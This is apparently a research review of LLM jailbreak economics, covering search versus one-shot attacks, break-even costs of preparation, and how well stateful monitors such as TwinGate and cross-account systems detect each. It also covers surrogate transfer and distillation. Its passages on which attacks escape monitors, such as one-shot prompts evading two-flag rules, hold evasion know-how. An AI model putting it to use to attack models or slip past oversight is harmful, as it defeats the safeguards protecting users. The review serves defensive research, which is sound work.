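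If M of the 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, they estimated p as M/20 and used the formula above to calculate how often repeated first turns would succeed. Over the 100 requests combined, repetition had a higher success rate than the adaptive attack at every length from two turns to ten.

The result held after an automated search improved the attacker model's instructions, raising first-turn success from 20% to 26%. The adaptive attack did better only when the attacker also received successes and failures from other runs, and then by a negligible margin. Kramár and colleagues decided to use only the first turn in their main experiments.

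If anything, the estimation method makes the finding stronger, because its formula underestimates the success of repetition when averaged over many samples. Suppose a request has a 3% chance of success per attempt. More than half the time, 20 runs would produce no first-turn success, and the formula would then put the chance of success through repetition at zero. The real chance of success in ten tries would be 26%.

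Even so, this result comes from one attacker model working on one kind of request, and other searches may use feedback better. The figures from He and colleagues allow a rough check. PAIR's first prompt worked on 0.8% of requests, averaged over the five models. Five independent attempts at that average rate could succeed on at most 4% of requests, but PAIR reached 29.8% within five calls. Its later prompts must have been much better than its first, although either a poor starting prompt or useful feedback could explain the difference.

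TAP's results, by contrast, provide no evidence that the target's answers helped. Its first prompt worked on 16.4% of requests. Within five calls, repetition alone could have raised that to as much as 59%, but TAP reached only 36.4%.

The Gemini finding is evidence against adaptive search but doesn't support one-shot attacks, because repeating the first turn ten times still uses up to ten target calls and succeeds more often than sending one prompt. The improvement from 20% to 26% is more relevant to one-shot attacks, since it came from preparation and applies to the first call.

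### When does preparation pay for itself?

*TRACE* (2026) calculates the cost per successful jailbreak by dividing the average cost per request by the attack success rate. In the tests by He and colleagues, TAP succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-4o and averaged 27.5 target calls per request, so it used 27.5 / 0.85, or about 32.4, calls per success.

Suppose an attacker instead spends 200 calls on preparation and can then succeed 60% of the time with one call. The 60% is an assumption, not a measurement. After n requests, the attacker has made 200 + n calls and can expect 0.6n successes. Preparation becomes cheaper per success when

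(200 + n) / 0.6n < 32.4,

which happens from the 11th request. By then, the prepared attacker has made 211 calls and can expect 6.6 successes, while tree search would have taken about 303 calls to get 9.4. Preparation is slightly cheaper per success at that point, but it also leaves more requests unanswered.

More generally, the break-even number of requests is

F / (qc − 1),

where F is the number of preparatory calls, q is the one-shot success rate, and c is the search's cost per success. The table keeps c at 32.4 and varies the other two. The smallest value of F is the six calls that AdaptPrint used to identify a model, and the largest is the 9,036 that Shukla and colleagues spent on trying out known jailbreaks.

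| Preparatory calls | 60% one-shot success | 30% | 10% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 request | 1 | 3 | Never |
| 200 | 11 | 23 | 90 | Never |
| 9,036 | 491 | 1,038 | 4,043 | Never |

At 3%, each success takes about 33 calls before counting preparation, so the one-shot attack always takes more calls than the search. The rows also aren't equally realistic. Six calls may be enough to identify a model, but knowing its name doesn't guarantee a prompt that works 60% of the time.

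The number of calls a search needs is uncertain too. Results from He and colleagues for TAP on GPT-4o, with a different set of requests or a different attacker model, imply 28 to 37 calls per success, which would put the break-even point in the first example at 10 to 13 requests. This range leaves out a run with a reported success rate of 71% and an average of 18.1 calls, because those figures can't both be right under the paper's definition. The failures alone would bring the average to 29 calls.

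A search that gives up early can also need far fewer calls per success. Averaged over the five models, TAP used about 54 calls per success with a budget of 100, and at most 22 with a budget of ten. If stopping early halved the calls per success on GPT-4o, the preparation in the first example would take 23 requests instead of 11 to save as many calls as it used.

Giving up early lowers the cost per success because the easy requests succeed first. This suits an attacker who doesn't mind which requests succeed, but one who needs a particular answer has more reason to keep searching after the first prompt fails.

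### Learning from one request to the next

Preparation can happen during the attack itself. *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks* (Gohil, 2025) introduces JCB, an attack that starts with 20 prompts and picks one for each attempt. When a prompt succeeds on one request, JCB becomes more likely to choose it for others. It also replaces words with synonyms, without calling an attacker model.

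Gohil reports that JCB averages 3.42 queries per successful jailbreak on five Llama models, compared with 59.18 for TAP. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the average includes only requests that succeeded. JCB could make up to 4,000 queries for 400 requests to these models, and it succeeded on only 26.7% of them. If it used all 4,000, it made about 37 queries per success.

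The results for individual models show the same problem. JCB's fewest reported queries per success, 2.10, came on Llama 2 70B, where its success rate was also lowest, at about 13%. The TAP figures also came from an earlier paper rather than a new test under the same conditions.

Leaving out preparation can distort a comparison even more. Gohil's table lists an average of 8.51 queries per success for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds up a library of strategies. But Gohil counts up to 360,000 queries on a target model when the learning stages are included. When He and colleagues counted a shorter version of that learning toward the budget, the attack averaged 51.2 target calls per request.

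JCB shows that an attacker can learn across requests without a large separate effort. It is less clear how well this works on current commercial models. JCB succeeded on 86% of requests to DeepSeek-V3.1, but on 24.5% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 8.75% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all three models date from 2025.

Based on FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues estimate that a random search through combinations of known techniques costs about $58 per universal jailbreak (a reusable prompt) for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who used the $58 prompt for 100 requests would add 58 cents to the cost of each. These estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

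Finding such a prompt took many calls to the target models. The first round alone tested 1,000 random combinations on every model, each with 40 harmful requests, which took at least 40,000 calls per model. Of those combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Human skill made the search far more productive. Of 500 combinations put together by one experienced tester, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) were on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% in the random search. The dollar estimates cover only the random search, so they don't include the tester's years of practice.

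Another tool for building reusable one-shot prompts costs 0.03% to 4.96% as much as rival attacks, according to its developers. This comparison is meaningful only if it includes the cost of building the prompts.

### When preparation is a poor investment

The break-even example compares preparation with tree search, but an attacker could also send a known jailbreak once without preparing. Suppose that would work 50% of the time, and 200 calls of preparation would raise the rate to 60%. Leaving out the preparation, the average number of calls per success falls only from 2 to 1.67. The attacker would need 1,000 requests to make up for the 200 preparation calls, compared with 11 when the alternative is tree search.

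Preparation therefore makes little sense on a model where popular jailbreaks already work, unless failed attempts have other consequences, such as a suspended account. It is more useful on a model like GPT-OSS-20B, which is vulnerable to some jailbreaks but resists one that works well on other models.

Extensive preparation is rarely worthwhile for someone with only one or two requests, whatever the target. A provider can also make the preparation worthless by changing the model or its filters before the attacker has used the prompt often enough to justify the work. And if the attacker has to write a new prompt for every request, as seems to be the case with Fable 5, much of the preparation must be repeated each time.

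An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has no account to lose and pays only for computing time, so making fewer calls to the model is worth much less. Thousands of failed attempts may then be cheaper than a few hours of an expert's time.

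## Is a one-shot attack harder to detect?

For a single harmful request, a one-shot attack is probably harder to detect than a search, because it gives the provider less to notice. There is no direct measurement of the difference, however. A literature search turned up no study that runs both kinds of attack against the same deployed detection system and counts how many of each it catches. The usual argument has three premises:

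1. A search sends the target many similar prompts, and the target refuses many of them.
2. The provider can link those prompts to one account.
3. A one-shot attack leaves no such sequence.

A search leaves a run of failed calls before its first success, though some of them return harmless answers rather than refusals. How similar the prompts are depends on the method. Best-of-N can send thousands of versions of the same text, while PAIR can change the whole framing from one call to the next.

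Some evidence suggests that refused prompts help a defender anticipate later ones. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, placed a small model in front of the target to rewrite each incoming prompt. When the target refuses a prompt, the small model treats it as harmful and learns from it. They tested this defence against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm. The rate of harmful responses, as measured with Llama Guard, was 67% with no defence, 40% with the rewriting model alone, and 23% when that model also learned from refusals. The defence can't learn this way from a one-shot prompt that works, because the target doesn't refuse it.

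In a one-shot attack, the provider can still see the harmful request and, if the attack works, the harmful answer. A successful search gives the provider the same kind of evidence in its final exchange, plus the failed attempts before it.

### How much do the failed attempts matter?

Suppose a monitor flags each attack prompt with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. It then has a 5% chance of flagging a one-shot attack. For a search of n calls, the chance of at least one flag is

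1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 79% for 30 calls. That is a realistic length, close to the average for tree search on GPT-4o in the tests by He and colleagues.

The attacker's gain from sending only one prompt depends on how well the monitor judges a single exchange:

| Chance of a flag per call | One call | 30 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 99.9% |
| 89% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

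The last row uses a result from *CT0* (2026). In one test, its classifier caught 89% of disguised harmful requests but also flagged 6.7% of harmless requests written in a similar style. At that detection rate, a one-shot attacker is only slightly less likely to be caught than a searcher.

Acting on a single flag also affects honest users. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, an honest user who sends 30 of them has about a 3% chance of being flagged at least once. With 10,000 such users and one attacker making a 30-call search, the provider would flag about 300 honest accounts on average and still miss the attacker 21% of the time.

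The provider could wait for a second flag before acting. Under the same assumptions, only 0.04% of honest users would get two flags, so the provider would wrongly act against about four accounts in 10,000 instead of 300. The monitor would still catch 45% of the 30-call searches. But a one-shot attacker who sends a single request can't trigger two flags, so this rule would never catch them.

These figures probably overstate how much repetition raises the chance of detection, because flags on similar prompts aren't independent. A monitor that misses one version of a prompt is likely to miss the next. Suppose the monitor flags each prompt 10% of the time in half of all searches and never in the other half, perhaps because it is more accurate on some subjects than others. The average is still 5% per prompt, but the monitor would catch only 48% of 30-call searches. If it flagged every prompt in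 5% of searches and none in the rest, a search would be no easier to detect than a one-shot attack.

False flags also cluster on certain honest users. A toxicologist or a security researcher may get several in a week, while most people get none. Waiting for a second flag would therefore protect these users less than calculated.

### One prompt per request can still add up

The comparison so far assumes the attacker has only one request and the prompt works. An attacker who fails on one request and moves on to another also leaves a series of failures.

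Let q be the success rate of a one-shot attack and p the chance of a flag per call. If the attacker sends one prompt for each new request until one succeeds, the chance of at least one flag along the way is

p / (p + q − pq).

With p at 5%, this gives:

| One-shot success rate | Average calls until first success | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 | 8% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 15% |
| 10% | 10 | 34% |
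| 3% | 33 | 64% |
| 0.42% | 238 | 93% |

Franco measured the two lowest success rates, for persuasion on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. At the Fable 5 rate, an attacker would need about 238 attempts per success, which would be conspicuous. Tree search could be even more visible on Fable 5, where it succeeded on 5% of requests with up to 24 calls per request, or up to about 480 calls per success.

How much harder a one-shot attack is to detect depends largely on its success rate. A prompt that works 60% of the time usually leaves few traces, but one that almost never works leaves many if the attacker keeps trying.

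### Does the preparation leave traces?

Preparation can be easier to detect than the attack. If a commercial service had a 5% chance of flagging each call, the 9,036 exploratory jailbreak attempts in the bandit experiment by Shukla and colleagues would produce about 450 flags. Even if the attacker then needed only one call per request, it would take 312 requests before their total number of harmful prompts was no higher than that of an attacker who made a 30-call search for every request.

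Other preparation is much harder to notice. Reading published test results and testing prompts on a privately run surrogate model send nothing to the provider. Fingerprinting does send queries to the target, but AdaptPrint's few questions look like ordinary customer use, so a provider that flagged them would also flag many of its customers.

A provider might still connect such questions to a later attack from the same account. This would be easier after the attack, when an investigator has a reason to read the account's history. Before the attack, the questions give little sign of what the user intends.

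### When many people send the same prompt

A prompt that circulates online can become recognisable even if each person sends it only once. Suppose 1,000 people each use the same jailbreak once, and each use has a 0.1% chance of leading to a human review. The chance of at least one review is 63%, and for 5,000 people it is more than 99%. Once reviewers know the prompt, the provider can look for its distinctive wording or train a classifier on it, and the prompt will be less likely to work for later users.

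The same applies to one person who reuses a prompt. Someone who uses one of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks for 100 requests sends 100 prompts that share much of their text. Each request gets only one attempt, but a monitor can look for the repetition in the account's history.

He and colleagues found a hint of this effect. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, their attack succeeded less often when it included a widely known format (46% of requests within 20 calls, compared with 57% without it). They suggest that the model is more sensitive to recognisable jailbreak structures. However, the test had only 100 requests, and it measured success rather than detection, so it can't show whether a monitor noticed anything.

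### Stateful detection began with images

Stateful detection is monitoring that records earlier queries and looks for connections between them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed it for image classifiers. The attacker in that paper wants an adversarial example, an image with small changes that make the classifier mislabel it. Finding one through black-box access usually takes thousands of queries with nearly identical images.

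The detector works in three steps:

1. It saves each account's recent images as short lists of numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar-looking images similar numbers.
2. For each new image, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar images in the account's history.
3. If that average is below a threshold, it reports an attack, and the operator can close the account.

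Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that, if users sent the classifier's training images in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of them. They then ran two existing attacks on a classifier for small pictures:

| Attack | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |

The detector needs 50 saved images before it can report an attack, and it clears the history after each report. It could therefore have reported at most about 294 detections for one attack and 6,504 for the other, and it reached around 98% of the maximum in each case. Both attacks still succeeded every time. The defence works by making them expensive, because an attacker who loses an account at each detection would need hundreds or thousands of accounts.

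The 0.1% false-positive rate comes from unrelated pictures in random order, but real users may send several photographs of the same thing. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, so comparing individual queries produces false positives.

Later work tried to detect more of each attack's queries. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised the original detector for identifying only a small proportion of them. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. Attackers adapted, and researchers are still revising the approach. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds a check for patterns over time in the classifier's answers.

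Chen and colleagues also wrote that monitoring a sequence of queries "by definition" can't detect an attack that needs no earlier queries, such as one prepared entirely on a surrogate model. They recommended combining monitoring with a separate defence against those attacks.

The comparison between adversarial images and jailbreaks is imperfect, because a monitor that reads the model's answer has more evidence to examine in a jailbreak. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model writes something harmful, whereas an adversarial image can look like an ordinary picture and the classifier outputs only a label.

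### Linking prompts to language models

Much of the recent work on language models concerns decomposition attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful goal into questions that each look harmless. These attacks differ from both one-shot jailbreaks and the searches discussed so far, but detecting them also requires connecting several prompts.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that monitors individual users. The system keeps the 30 most suspicious prompts from a user's history and uses a language model to predict from them whether the user is trying to do harm. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as that model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a specially trained version of Llama Guard. The design assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's queries to that user.

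*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by ignoring accounts. It uses a model trained to place questions that serve the same harmful goal close together, even if they share little wording. It compares each new request with earlier requests from all users and blocks the new one if it is close enough to any of them. A second model recognises near-duplicates of earlier requests and reuses the earlier decision, which reduces false positives.

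TwinGate blocked at least one question for more than 76% of harmful goals and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. At a rate of 0.2%, a user who sends 30 harmless requests would have a nearly 6% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors were independent.

In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker typically got one or two answers first. The first request gets through unless it resembles one already in the history. A one-shot attack could therefore get through undetected, although another user's earlier request could provide the match.

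Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that compares activity across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspiciousness. The system groups related requests from all users, and when a group has gathered enough suspicious activity, a language model reviews the evidence together. In simulated traffic, they compared this with using the ordinary monitor alone:

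| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests. The improvement is moderate, and the false-positive rates would be hard to accept on a large service. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a provider handling a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. The monitor's advantage also narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic would probably contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

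The closest evidence on one-shot attacks comes from the same study. Six testers who fully understood how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it, sending more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. The monitor flagged ordinary jailbreaks more often as related activity built up across sessions, because the testers reused variants of the same attacks. This supports the idea that repetition makes jailbreaks easier to detect. But the testers were developing their attacks as they went, so the result doesn't show how often the monitor would catch a prompt prepared elsewhere and sent once.

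A longer conversation doesn't always make an attack easier to detect. In the same exercise, the flagging rate rose early in a conversation and then stopped rising. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that a monitor that added up warning signs within each conversation raised an alarm in 12% of conversations with a successful jailbreak and 15% of those without one.

### What providers say about enforcement

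Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids attempts to circumvent safety protections, so even a failed jailbreak can be a violation. Google says it notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict repeat violators' access to its AI products or to their whole Google account.

Google keeps Gemini API prompts, accompanying context and responses for 55 days to detect violations, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page. Authorised employees may review anything that the automated systems flag. Google could therefore find a one-shot attack weeks later, for instance after learning about a new jailbreak. By then the attacker would already have the answer, so detection would mainly affect their future access.

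Business customers face similar monitoring. According to Google Cloud's *abuse monitoring* page, safety classifiers and other tools analyse logged data, and employees may contact the customer about flagged prompts. Google may suspend or end access for "recurring or severe abuse", which leaves room to act on a single severe request. For models it calls "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's, Google Cloud says both Google and the model's provider run such tools.

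The evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic is less direct. He and colleagues write that repeated adversarial queries may lead to warnings, restricted access or suspension, citing Google's safety settings, an OpenAI help page about account warnings and an Anthropic guide to mitigating jailbreaks. This evidence is consistent with the argument that searches carry more risk, but it doesn't show how many failed attempts either company tolerates.

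Anthropic has also described a case, recounted by Brown and colleagues, in which attackers used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from different sessions. The case confirms that a provider can link such activity, at least after the fact. It can't show how often providers succeed, because the attacks they miss don't appear in their reports.

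## Why do some jailbreaks work on more than one model?

When an attacker prepares a jailbreak on a surrogate model, the target's provider sees nothing beforehand. But the preparation only helps if the prompt transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it wasn't made for. Transfer is common but unreliable. Prompts that PAIR made for Vicuna worked on GPT-4 only 27% of the time, and jailbreaks written in verse worked far better on some models than on others.

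There are three main explanations for transfer:

- **Shared representations.** A model turns each prompt into an internal representation, a long list of numbers from which it produces its response. If two models represent prompts in similar ways, a prompt that gets around one model's refusal training may get around the other's.
- **Similar safety training.** Developers may teach their models to refuse using similar collections of harmful requests, which would leave similar gaps.
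- **General helpfulness.** Developers train all chat models to follow instructions and to help with plausible purposes. A framing that exploits this could work on models that have little else in common.

All three explanations could be partly true. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence and argues for shared representations.

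### Strength and success

Angell and colleagues sent each prompt to each model ten times. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the mean of the ten scores, and its success as the highest.

Suppose one prompt scores 0.6 all ten times, while another scores 0 nine times and 1 once. The first has a strength and a success of 0.6, while the second has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Nearly one prompt in five was erratic like the second, with ten scores that ranged from 0 to 1.

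The study counts a prompt as working on the target if its success is at least 0.5, so one harmful response in ten is enough. That makes the measure closer to ASR@10 than to the success rate of a one-shot attack. An attacker who sent a prompt with that one-in-ten rate once would fail 90% of the time, but the study would still count it as a successful transfer.

### How alike are two models?

Angell and colleagues compare two models' representations by looking at which prompts are close together in each model. They can't compare the representations number by number, because the lists of numbers may have different lengths and the numbers may mean different things.

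Take four prompts, about baking bread, baking a cake, pricing a cake and filing a tax return, and link each one to its nearest neighbour:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baking bread | Baking a cake | Baking a cake |
| Baking a cake | Baking bread | Baking bread |
| Filing a tax return | Pricing a cake | Pricing a cake |
| Pricing a cake | Baking a cake | Filing a tax return |

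The models have three links in common, and each has one link that the other lacks. That makes five different links in total, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. In general, if the models share a fraction s of their links, the similarity is

s / (2 − s).

The real measurement used 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. At a similarity of 0.5, two models would share about 67 of a prompt's 100 neighbours. If each model's neighbours were random, the two would share about one.

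Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts so that the measure wouldn't depend on how the models handle refusals. They took the representations from a point 80% of the way through each model's layers, because similarity at that depth predicted transfer best. Choosing the depth this way probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on a new set of models.

### Similar models and strong transfer

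In their main experiment, Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten responses to each prompt from each model, just over two million in total.

For each pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted whether it would work on the other (the target). They used the AUC, which here is the probability that a prompt that worked on the target had a higher strength on the source than a prompt that failed on the target.

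In this sample, high similarity between two models was enough for strong transfer but wasn't necessary. Highly similar pairs never had low transfer scores, while dissimilar pairs had both low and high ones.

Angell and colleagues describe 380 pairs of models, but they count each pair twice, once in each direction. Similarity is the same in both directions, and they averaged the two AUC scores, so there are only 190 separate comparisons. These aren't independent, because each model appears in 19 of them.

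The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens as models grow. Only six of the 20 models are that large, so this result is based on 15 pairs of models. Three of the six are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of model family.

The AUC can also be high when few prompts transfer. If a target gave harmful help on only 1% of the prompts, but those were the strongest on the source model, the AUC would be close to 1. The score therefore measures how useful a surrogate is for choosing between prompts, not how often the chosen prompt will work.

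Some of the predictability may come from the requests themselves. Many models are likely to answer a mild request in almost any wording, while a very dangerous one is likely to fail on most of them. This would raise the AUC for every pair, including dissimilar ones. Comparing different wordings of the same request, as the narrow safety proxy study did, would remove that effect.

### Making one model more like another

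Angell and colleagues then tried to create similarity through distillation, which trains one model (the student) on another's answers. The student served as the surrogate and the other model as the target. The student was trained only on the target's answers to harmless instructions, so its training data included none of the target's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

They did this for three pairs of models from different families:

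| Target | Student | Increase in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10–0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10–0.12 |

For the largest pair, the increase means the models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours to about 59.

Transfer also improved. Angell and colleagues took the prompts that were strong on the student and calculated their average success on the target. This average rose for all three pairs at every threshold they used for "strong", from 0.5 to 0.9.

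These gains appear only in charts, without exact numbers. On the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, the charted averages lie between about 0.9 and 1 for one pair and between about 0.5 and 0.8 for the others. An average already around 0.9 had little room to improve.

In this part of the experiment, the target never changed, so distillation didn't make any of the 10,329 prompts more effective against it. Distillation changed which prompts counted as strong on the student, which made the student a better predictor of which prompts would work on the target. For example, if two of the student's four strongest prompts before distillation worked on the target, and three of its four strongest afterwards did, the transfer rate would rise from 50% to 75%.

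Angell and colleagues also created new prompts by optimising suffixes on each student, before and after distillation, so the prompts themselves could improve. Those made on the distilled student always transferred better, but their success rates were often low. Even after distillation, average success on the target was around 0.1 or less with the 14-billion-parameter student and around 0.25 or less with the 7-billion-parameter student. These averages use the best of ten responses, so the averages for a single response would be lower.

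The study used only open-weight models as sources and targets, with the commercial model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The results therefore don't show how much distillation would help against a commercial service, where a system prompt and filters also affect the outcome. The students also learned from answers to 52,000 instructions, far more target calls than fingerprinting takes.

### What the intervention can establish

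The correlation between similarity and transfer could come from something that affects both. In 57 of the 190 pairs, both models come from the same family. Models in a family often share training data and design, and may share safety examples, so they could represent prompts similarly and have the same weaknesses without one causing the other. General ability could also explain the correlation, because some jailbreaks work only on models capable enough to follow complicated instructions.

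Distillation experiments avoid much of this problem because they compare the same student before and after training, with the same target. Differences in family, size and original training data therefore can't explain the change. This is good evidence that training on a target's harmless answers makes a surrogate more useful.

It is weaker evidence that similarity was the reason, because the training could have changed other things:

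- **How easily the student refuses.** Suppose training made the student harder to jailbreak. Only the most broadly effective prompts would still count as strong, and those would do better on almost any target. Reporting how many prompts passed the bar before and after training would help to rule this out.
- **How well it follows instructions.** A more capable student might respond properly to complicated jailbreaks that used to confuse it, and so predict other capable models better.
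- **How it writes.** The student may have picked up the target's usual way of opening or organising an answer, which could affect how suffixes optimised on it perform elsewhere.

Distillation risks changing which requests the student refuses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them safer, but the training made them less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). Angell and colleagues tried to prevent such a change by including the student's own refusals in the training, but this doesn't guarantee that its behaviour stayed the same.

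Similarity and transfer also changed at different times, with similarity rising sharply early in training and then levelling off. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but another cause is also possible.

A useful control would train the same student on harmless answers from an unrelated model. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, similarity to that target couldn't be the explanation. Angell and colleagues ran a different control, distilling one Llama model into a smaller one. Similarity hardly changed, perhaps because the two models were already closely related. Angell and colleagues don't say whether transfer changed, but an increase in transfer without an increase in similarity would count against their explanation.

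The conference version of the paper is *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026). One copy of its abstract says that raising similarity through distillation "causally" increases transfer, and another says "systematically". "Systematically" fits the evidence better, because the experiment shows that distillation increases transfer but doesn't show that the greater similarity causes the increase.

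### Which explanation fits best?

Shared representations can explain why highly similar models never had weak transfer, but not why some dissimilar models had strong transfer. General helpfulness can explain the strong transfer, since a framing that relies on something all chat models have learned should work even on models that are otherwise quite different. This also fits the bandit experiment by Shukla and colleagues, in which some jailbreaks had high average success rates across all the models tested.

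The 2026 version reports that jailbreaks transfer far more often when they give the model a persona than when they disguise the request with a cipher. Angell and colleagues argue that prompts in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. But the helpfulness explanation also predicts this difference, because developers train models to take on roles. Ciphers might also fail to transfer simply because a small model that can't decode a message can't give harmful help with it, however weak its safeguards are.

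Similar safety training is harder to assess. The distillation result is evidence that it isn't the complete explanation, because transfer improved even though the student saw none of the target's safety examples. But it could still explain much of the transfer between ordinary models, particularly within a family. Researchers could test this by giving the same safety training to models with different original training, and different safety training to copies of one model. If transfer followed the safety data, that would strongly support this explanation. The 2026 abstract describes transfer as a consequence of aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

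Research on the internals of single models offers some indirect support for a common weakness. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how one class of jailbreak shifts a model's internal activity. They could use this shift to make other, very different classes less effective, which suggests that the classes work partly through the same mechanism. If several models have that mechanism, one prompt could work on all of them. However, detectors trained to predict success for one kind of attack often do badly on another, so jailbreaks don't seem to have everything in common.

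Whether an adversarial suffix works on more than one model may depend partly on the request it is attached to. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer, one of which is how a model reacts to the request without a suffix. This suggests that some apparent differences between suffixes come from the requests researchers tested them on.

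### When transfer fails

Jailbreaks transfer between models less easily than early results suggested. In 2023, Zou and colleagues presented suffixes optimised on open models as "universal and transferable". Meade, Patel and Reddy responded in April 2024 with *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, which calls such suffixes triggers. That July, Schaeffer and colleagues published *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models*, about models that accept both pictures and text. Angell and colleagues cite the two later papers as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially when the target has had heavy safety training or training on human preferences.

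Lin, Han and others tried to explain these failures in 2025. According to Angell and colleagues, they argued that a suffix can depend too closely on the model it was optimised on, exploiting details of that model's behaviour that other models don't share. This would also help explain the low averages for optimised suffixes in the distillation experiment.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that attacks that change the input can transfer easily, because every model receives the input in the same form. Attacks that directly change a model's internal representation should transfer only if the models organise their representations in similar ways.

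For example, two networks could each take the numbers a and b and output a − b. Network A stores them as (a, b) and subtracts the second from the first. Network B stores them as (b, a) and subtracts the first from the second. Adding 1 to the input a raises both outputs by 1, because the networks compute the same function. An internal attack that adds 1 to the first stored number raises A's output by 1 but lowers B's by 1.

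*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves a result of this kind for a simple case, then tests the idea on larger models. Attacks on the internal representations of language models jailbroke the models they were made for but not others. With vision-language models, attacks on the shared input transferred, and attacks on representations could transfer when the models arranged their representations similarly enough.

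*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* uses the same argument to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between models. A language model receives text as discrete tokens, but a vision-language model converts an image into its internal representation through a component called a projector, which differs from model to model. A finely tuned change to an image therefore acts much like a change to one model's internal representation, even though every model receives the same image.

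This agrees with Angell and colleagues about internal similarity, at least for attacks that depend on it. It also suggests why a jailbreak written in ordinary language might not need such similarity, which would explain the strong transfer between some dissimilar models.

### How much does probing the actual target add?

If a good surrogate matches the target in most of the ways that matter to an attack, an attacker gains little from studying the target itself. In the most direct recent comparison, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) make small edits to a picture so that a commercial model describes a different scene. They first cover parts of the picture and see how a model's description changes, which helps them decide where to concentrate the edits.

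They tested two versions of the attack. One probes the target itself, with 121 queries per image. The other probes an open model, Qwen3-VL, and sends the target only the finished image. Both then optimise the image on the same surrogate models. The table also gives the best result from earlier methods that used surrogates without this kind of probing.

| Target | Probing the target | Probing a surrogate | Best earlier method |
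|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% (91.5–99.0%) | 93% (86.3–96.6%) | 96% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% (76.7–90.7%) | 81% (72.2–87.5%) | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (60.4–78.1%) | 64% (54.2–72.7%) | 20% |

*Success on 100 image pairs per target, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.*

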